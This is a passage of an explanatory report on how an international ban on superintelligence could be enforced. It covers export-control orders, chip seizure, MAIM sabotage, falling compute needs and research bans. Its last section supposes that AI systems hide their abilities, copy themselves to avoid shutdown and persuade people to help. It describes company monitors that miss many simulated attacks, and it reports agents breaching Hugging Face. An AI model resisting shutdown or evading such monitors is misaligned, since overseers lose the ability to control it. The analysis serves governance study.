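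Withdrawing permission is quicker than prosecuting, and a company with customers, shareholders and a known address usually obeys. In the clearest case so far, which involved two of Anthropic's models, the US government used export controls because it had no licensing law for AI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which brought similar abilities to the public with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

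The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned officials about jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic had heard of one that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

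Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

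The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, reportedly about 100. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to the government "picking the customers".

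A government can evidently take a frontier model out of use within hours if the developer wants to obey the law and runs the model on computers it controls. The same order would have achieved little against a model that anyone could download. It also left the weights intact, and its terms did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training new ones. A government enforcing a ban would have to secure the weights and the chips as well. It would also need a better process. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and transparent rules. Just Security mentions speculation that the government had singled the company out, since the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Such suspicions are hard to settle because the order was not published.

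### Registering, moving and seizing chips

Confiscation is much easier if the government already knows where the chips are. Besides the 120-day deadline for registration, Scher and colleagues sketch a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. On the first day, officials would go to every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stop anyone from removing chips. They would be monitoring sites above 1,000 by day 10 and sites above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining clusters above the limit of 16 could take two years.

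Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them into monitored buildings, with foreign inspectors accompanying the larger transfers. Governments could encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips or subsidising their electricity. A government that took chips from law-abiding owners would generally have to pay for them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the state takes private property for public use. However, a court can order a violator to forfeit equipment used in a crime without compensation. The draft agreement's Executive Council could also require a state that broke the agreement to surrender hardware.

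Confiscation can leave the chips where they are. If inspectors cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and prove continually that they stay off. Scher and colleagues also want the coalition to develop chips that it can disable remotely.

Moving chips into a few large sites makes them easier to watch and easier for other countries to disable. But a government that later decides to break the agreement will have a larger ready-made cluster than if the chips had stayed scattered. Scher and colleagues mention several remedies that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, require several countries' approval for a chip to keep working, or place important data centres in third countries. All of these would give foreign governments power over an industry on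 which much of the economy may depend, and hackers could try to exploit the switches.

The most thorough option is to destroy the chips. States have done this with other dangerous equipment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships its members had to scrap, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared. AI chips are far more valuable to their owners than old battleships or nerve gas plants. Destroying the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would end most use of existing AI, and replacing them would cost around $630 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100.

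### What destroying the chips would buy

Destroying chips mainly helps by lengthening breakout time, which gives governments more time to notice a violation and act. The example in the table is a training run of 10^26 FLOP by a violator who wants 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

| What the violator starts with | What it must do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in monitored data centres | Expel the inspectors, restore any fast connections they removed, and train | About a month, plus any rewiring |
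| Chip factories but no chips | Make and install the chips, then train | At least three or four months |
| Neither | Rebuild the supply chain, make the chips, then train | A decade or more |

The middle row's estimate is based on China's expected 2026 output, which is fewer than 500,000 comparable chips according to figures cited by the Institute for Security and Technology. The final row's estimate is MIRI's. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain.

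They still leave both in place, partly because they think governments are more likely to accept such an agreement. They are optimistic that strong verification and political will can make up for the shorter warning. Whether this works depends on how many chips the violator has. Under the draft, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council approves an inspection. If the Council deliberated quickly, this would take a little over a week, which is less than the month that 100,000 H100s would need but more than the three days that a million would need.

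To keep breakout time from shrinking, the draft lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year and requires the Council's unanimous agreement before anyone transfers chipmaking equipment between members. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, since it would lose the hardware it needed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

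Breakout time also depends on the models a violator already has. A laboratory that has the weights of a frontier model, and can use that model to help with research, has less work to do than one that starts from scratch. Deleting the most capable models would therefore lengthen breakout time even if every chip stayed in place. Deletion would help only for models more capable than the best ones anyone can download.

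### Measures against other states

Courts and police cannot reach a foreign government, so other states would probably begin with economic pressure. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They could also stop those countries from renting chips remotely or using AI models online. An export cut-off works slowly against a country that already has many chips, because chips last several years. Economic sanctions are no quicker and sometimes fail altogether. The United Nations Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but the country has kept building nuclear weapons.

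The draft allows each member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any country is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. All of them must be proportionate and normally a last resort, and the attacker may not use them to annex territory or change a government. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

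Members do not need the Council's permission to attack, so neither the United States nor China could protect itself by blocking a decision there. But a government that needs no prior approval could act on bad intelligence, and the promise not to retaliate may not hold once its missiles have hit another country's data centre.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. A state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers other states if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects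 sabotage has less reason to start one.

A rival can start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the owner may blame bad luck. If covert methods fail, the rival can openly attack the cooling or power supply with malware, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

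Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these threats more predictable. Governments would explain in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles.

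MAIM protects the balance of power, but that does not always prevent an unaligned superintelligence. For example, a government that fears domination might be satisfied with stealing a rival's weights, which would leave two states with the dangerous model instead of one.

Critics doubt that the threats would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a rival may not be able to see an AI project or judge how dangerous it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier projects need enormous data centres and that most laboratories have remarkably weak security. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or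 without MAIM. Their reply is convincing for data centres, but satellites cannot detect a breakthrough in algorithms, and laboratories that improve their security against thieves will also keep out the spies on whom MAIM depends.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a state approaches superintelligence through steps that each look too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research by a large fleet of AIs as a red line. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits,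 since American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. But an attack that blacks out a country is immediately obvious, while laboratories are likely to automate research gradually, and rivals could easily disagree about whether a laboratory where people still approve some experiments has crossed the line.

Another objection is that a state loses little by trying. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government, note that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up without a project, just as it would have if it had abstained. Suppose the project costs *C*, success is worth *V*, and the chance of escaping sabotage is *q*. The state gains on average if

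q × V > C

If a state values success at 100 times the cost of trying, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. This would delay superintelligence but might not prevent it, and it could encourage the fortification that MAIM is supposed to avoid.

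The threat of sabotage may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect governments to accept sabotage more as they understand the stakes, and think that a clear escalation ladder makes miscalculation less likely. Still, a state can most credibly threaten small, covert attacks, which may only delay a project, and the attacks most likely to end one are also the most likely to start a war.

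Some of the critics would rather make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains less from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience could make war less likely, but it would also make a ban harder to enforce against a country that broke it.

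### What force achieved against nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq lost its most direct route to plutonium and never rebuilt the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower but easier to hide, and a decade later it was close to being able to make a bomb. Bombing during the 1991 Gulf War missed much of the programme. Inspectors found and dismantled it after Iraq's defeat.

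Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions, because it followed Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for four years.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched the uranium while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the overall delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran then expanded its hacking forces, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacking dozens of US banks and financial companies between 2011 and 2013.

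In June 2025, Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. A leaked early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. At the end of 2025 the inspectors still could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment.

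The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked better for a time. It lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying. Its weakness was political. The United States left in 2018, and Iran then gradually abandoned the limits.

Force has had a more lasting effect in at least one case. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. This somewhat supports the preference for covert action in MAIM, although Syria was also weak and soon fell into civil war.

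AI projects are in some ways easier targets than nuclear ones. Most large data centres stand above ground, and a violator that lost 100,000 advanced chips would struggle to replace them if the few companies that make them refused to sell. But a model with a trillion weights fits on a single portable drive, so a strike after training may destroy the data centre while a copy of the model survives elsewhere. The delay from a strike also helps less if researchers need decades to solve alignment than if they need two years.

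Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China have them, and nearly all frontier training takes place in those two countries. The nuclear record therefore offers some support for using force against a smaller state that breaks a ban, but very little for using it against either of the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

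## How long could a ban hold as AI gets cheaper to build?

Inspectors and armed forces can act only against projects that somebody has found, and the smallest dangerous project gets smaller every year. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit that is safe when governments adopt it becomes less safe over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, it falls from F₀ to F₁ in

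t = ln(F₀ / F₁) / ln(g) years

Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3 in their argument for the MIRI draft agreement. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the draft's upper limit, would take 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train it without approval, and the 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep unmonitored could do it within three weeks.

The draft's governing council could lower the limits to keep pace, but not for long. If it cut the 16-chip allowance threefold every year, the allowance would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. To go lower, the council would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

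Models trained with 10^24 FLOP today are not superintelligent, so the compute needed to train a superintelligence matters more, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose it is 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, roughly 20 times a low estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^26 FLOP after the same 4.2 years, and 10,000 H100s could finish the training in ten months. Inspectors can't reliably find clusters much smaller than that, so the ban would then become unreliable. Each further factor of ten in the starting requirement would add 2.1 years.

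### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho now thinks the true rate is higher. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is poor because many estimates come from drawing a line through the few models that reached some capability with the least compute, and companies often keep their compute secret. One such line implied an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year, because GPT-5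 came out a month after a rival model of similar ability and used about a fifth of the compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16× to 60× per year among models from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. This later evidence is therefore much less favourable to MIRI's draft than the figure the drafters used.

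These faster rates describe how quickly the compute needed to match existing models falls. Matching them is easier because a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. But a violator trying to build the first superintelligence would have no teacher at that level, so the fastest estimates probably overstate how quickly the compute needed to build one falls. They do apply to a violator trying to match the best existing model.

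A ban may also slow progress in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If good ideas help more in larger runs, much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale, and freezing the size of runs would end that part of the progress. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

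*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evidence for this link is that both have grown steadily. A period in which compute stopped growing would test it much better, but there hasn't been one.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a hundredfold fall |
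|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | 5.7 years |
| Ho's 2024 study, which the MIRI draft uses | 3× | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, all stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.0 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 20× (2× to 200×) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

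Better chips also make training cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of training a given model 4.5-fold a year, or a hundredfold in about three years. A ban could stop much of this by controlling chip production.

### Jumps and detours

A steady decline in the compute needed would at least give governments warning, but some advances come suddenly. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Early reasoning models, which write out chains of thought, brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI. A secret laboratory that made a discovery of this size could suddenly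 need far fewer chips, and inspectors would have no reason to suspect it.

Limits on training also miss gains that developers make afterwards. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that most existing rules assume capability comes from ever larger training runs on text. As companies turn to reasoning and other methods, Caputo expects more firms to reach dangerous capabilities and regulators to have more trouble deciding whom to watch. He proposes that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms. Most proposed bans permit inference, but dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

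Spreading training over many small sites would make hidden chips harder to find, and slow internet connections are becoming less of an obstacle to this kind of training. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Sending a terabyte over a fast home connection takes a little over two hours, which is tolerable if the sites do it only occasionally. *The Closing Window* notes that both frontier companies and small groups keep publishing improvements to these methods. One remedy is to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, since each site has to hold all or a large part of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little to train a model with a trillion weights in the usual way. Internet providers could also look for the traffic, though a competent violator might disguise it.

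Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that sells for $4,699, can hold a model of up to 227 billion weights. The latest freely downloadable models are bigger, with a trillion weights in Kimi K2.5 and 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In simulations by Ha, Rhee and colleagues (*HyPAIC*, 2026), eight linked Sparks ran Kimi K2.5 at an acceptable speed. The eight cost about $38,000 and draw less than 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Ha and colleagues, who work for the memory maker SK hynix, also simulated a single desktop machine with a new kind of stacked flash memory that was about as fast as the eight Sparks. Nobody sells that machine yet, and its power and cooling needs are still a problem.

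If a developer released the weights of a dangerous model, or a thief copied them, governments would have little chance of stopping people from running it. Deleting the model would not help much, because training leaves copies on many chips and nobody can prove that all of them are gone. *The Closing Window* therefore treats creating such a model, even without releasing it, as almost impossible to reverse.

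Scher and colleagues also worry about an approach other than deep learning, the method behind all frontier AI, which trains large neural networks. They think a successful alternative would probably need far less compute, and their agreement would not withstand it. The human brain is a reason to think they may be right. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match it. Thirty years at that speed come to about 10^24 operations, the same as MIRI's limit. But evolution shaped the brain before it learned anything, and nobody knows how to write equivalent software.

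### Forbidding the research

A ban that controls only chips would let all of this continue, so some drafters want to forbid the research that drives it. The MIRI draft would cover general improvements in AI capability and work that undermines inspection, such as training across scattered sites, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Known AI companies are relatively easy to check. Auditors could work inside them full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and software could scan code for new training methods without showing the code to foreign inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for better technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could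 enter the laboratories and read the companies' messages and work logs.

Secret projects are harder to catch, and inspectors would again rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher suggests offering informants cash rewards, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview experts, with an official from the expert's own country present to prevent abuse. Suppose 30,000 people had the relevant skills, which fits the drafters' estimate. Interviewing each of them twice a year would take 300 interviewers, each doing 200 interviews. But the number of experts depends heavily on the definition, and would rise to tens of millions if it included every software engineer and chip company employee.

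This would probably miss the research that matters. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips to test its method. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could notice that the code contained something new. That check may be the most useful for stopping small groups, though a state with a large hidden data centre could avoid it.

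The objections on grounds of freedom are serious, and the drafters accept some of them. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend this restriction only as necessary. Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers, and he warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or against legitimate science. Courts in many democracies would also resist a ban on publishing ideas. In 1979 an American judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Ideas about algorithms are easier to test than bomb designs and spread at least as easily.

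The most awkward problem is that safety research can also make AI cheaper to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, acknowledges in a footnote that people who study how existing models work would probably learn enough to build much more efficient ones long before they learned enough to align them. Governments would have to either restrict some of the research that the ban is meant to make time for or accept that this research shortens the ban.

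Even weak enforcement might slow progress a good deal, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the speed of progress were proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would give a tenth of the speed. The loss would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas. The table's middle column assumes that speed follows the square root of effort, so a tenth of the effort gives about a third of the original speed.

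| Yearly fall before the ban | Hundredfold fall if research continues | With a tenth of the effort, square-root case | With a tenth of the effort, proportional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 6.3 years | 20 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 15 years |

### When AI does the research

All these figures are based on the assumption that people do the research. A secret project now needs chips and experts, who might reveal it. Scher points out that it will need only chips once AI systems can do the work. A small site could use some of its chips to run a capable model that proposes ideas and the rest to test them. Close monitoring would be easier to justify for AI systems than for people, because AI systems could not object on grounds of privacy, but inspectors could monitor only the systems they knew about.

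AI is already taking over part of this work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed a very large piece of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Writing code faster is still some way from doing research without human help. Scher suggests that an agreement could cap code at 5% of training data and reject models that score too well on tests of AI research. These rules might hold back new models, but they would not affect models that people can already download, and no test can yet establish the most a model can do.

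The largest uncertainty in any estimate of a ban's length is how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Epoch AI analyzes this using the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If the returns are above 1, progress from self-improving AI systems accelerates, and if they are below 1, it slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides. Ho leans against such an acceleration because large training runs may be necessary for large gains, but still gives around a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold improvement in one year. That would reduce a 10^28 FLOP run to 10^23, which 16 H100s could complete in about six months.

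A hidden project would have far less compute for experiments than the companies in Ho's estimate. Phil Trammell also writes in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers might run into limits on how far they can divide a problem and recombine the results. Both points favour the ban, but they don't help much if a company automates its research legally before the ban starts and its models leak, which is a strong argument for starting early.

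### Estimates of how long a ban could last

The most definite estimate comes from the Berkeley researchers behind the hardwired pause, who say a ban could hold for a decade or more, depending on gains in training efficiency. In Mint, three of them also assume a good enough census of existing chips, strict monitoring of chip factories, and governments patient enough to value a lasting agreement over an immediate advantage. They argue that a violator would currently need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond Astra, and would have to disguise them all as a commercial service.

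Suppose the violator needs 300,000 H100-equivalents today and inspectors reliably find anything above 10,000. The requirement can then fall thirtyfold before the pause becomes unsafe. For the pause to last a decade, the requirement can fall by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. At a threefold annual rate the margin lasts 3.1 years, and at tenfold only 1.5, so a decade-long pause depends on research slowing sharply. In the square-root case, a starting rate of threefold slows to roughly 1.4-fold, but a starting rate of tenfold would still use up the margin in under five years.

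This calculation leaves out wear on hidden training chips, which the violator could not replace. Late in the ban, a group that needed 10,000 chips might be unable to find them. It is plausible that the ban could hold for a decade if the chip census is good and research slows.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which compute keeps growing. Two rivals that both comply stay level in capability, but each year, either one could pass the frozen frontier faster if it started cheating. The time available to catch a cheat therefore shrinks, so monitoring has to become more intensive and may eventually cost more than the two governments will pay. The paper applies this analysis to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that includes a five-year pause, and concludes that whether the agreement would fail before the five years end depends on its terms. Capping the number of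 chips would make the time to catch a cheat shrink more slowly.

Supporters of longer bans acknowledge that such bans have limits. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of decades may not be practical. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of ending the ban and building superintelligence themselves. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects a permanent ban because research probably cannot be stopped completely and a ban that lasted forever would probably require draconian control of what people think and do. It proposes using the time a ban provides to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, so that more capable researchers can attempt alignment. That would take decades, which is longer than a ban could hold under most of the calculations above.

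### Would progress jump when a ban ended?

When a ban ended, developers could exploit the accumulated hardware overhang and any new ideas all at once. Suppose a five-year ban stopped only large training runs. If chips improved 1.5-fold a year, they would provide 7.6 times as much compute per dollar by the end, and if training methods improved threefold a year, they would be 243 times as efficient. A developer with the same budget could then train with the equivalent of about 1,800 times as much compute. Society would go through changes in months that would otherwise have taken years, and safety researchers would have little time to study each new generation of models.

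AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and rose little until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft in the meantime. It then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. Prohibition in the United States showed no sign of a jump either, as Americans drank less after it ended in 1933 than they had before it began.

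AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, for several reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and the rules that replaced the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA were stricter than those before it. Investors and talented people leave a field that the law has closed. Demand for the chips used in AI also falls, and AI is one of the main reasons anyone improves them.

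A reader replied on the AI Impacts site that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The historical cases are also weak comparisons, since nobody had a strong military or commercial reason to build the fastest car. Navies did matter to governments, and in the online discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* the author allowed that something similar might have happened to the US Navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers. The evidence makes a jump less likely than the simple argument implies, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen if one government broke a ban, because investors and researchers would then have strong reasons to return quickly.

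The size of an overhang depends mostly on what a ban allows to continue. Capping chip production removes the hardware part and restricting research removes much of the rest, so the measures that make a ban last longer also make it safer to end. A pause that only idles existing chips is less safe to end, and the AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff once an agreement ended.

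Whether a pause reduces risk also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its compute grows. The pause carries some risk because the laboratory keeps running its current model, but afterwards the laboratory catches up quickly and spends less time with the more dangerous models that follow. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the pause and avoids 0.201 afterwards. The two amounts are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total because the current model is by then dangerous itself. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises in proportion to its speed. If it rises faster, the rush after even an early pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

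## Can a dangerous AI that already exists be stopped?

Limits on training do little once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Governments' remaining options depend mostly on where the model is. If it runs only in its developer's data centres, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government restricted them. If the weights have reached computers that nobody has identified, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that control would require much more invasive measures and may not be possible.

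A dangerous AI that already exists can be hard to stop mainly because it can copy itself. If a model has made 1,000 copies and responders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the chance per copy is 99.99%, the chance of finding them all rises to about 90%. A copy stored on a disk sends no traffic and uses almost no power, so searchers have little to detect until somebody runs it.

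Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training did, and a few linked desktop computers may be enough even for a very large model. But one copy on such machines may not be very dangerous. An AI that needed thousands of fast copies to do serious damage would have to take over a lot of hardware, whose owners might notice.

Unlike a data centre, a running AI can also resist. A capable system might hide its abilities, copy itself when it expects a shutdown, or persuade people to help it. It may even know governments' emergency procedures, since anything published about them can end up in training data.

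### Stopping it inside the company

No single switch can turn off the strongest AI systems, because they run across many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes what companies are building instead. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but the agent keeps running if nobody acts on the alert. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

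A brake like this works only if something triggers it. Anthropic tested its monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitors caught 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and never detected 20 others.

Salesforce sells a tool that instead blocks the passwords and access keys an agent needs for its work. This should stop an agent that depends on the accounts of the company using it, but it would not stop a model whose weights somebody had copied to another company's servers.

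Outsiders may notice trouble before the developer does. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in July 2026 Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were, and disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI tools with letting it analyse the attack in hours instead of days. But it was removing intruders from its own network, which is much easier than finding copies of an AI on strangers' computers.

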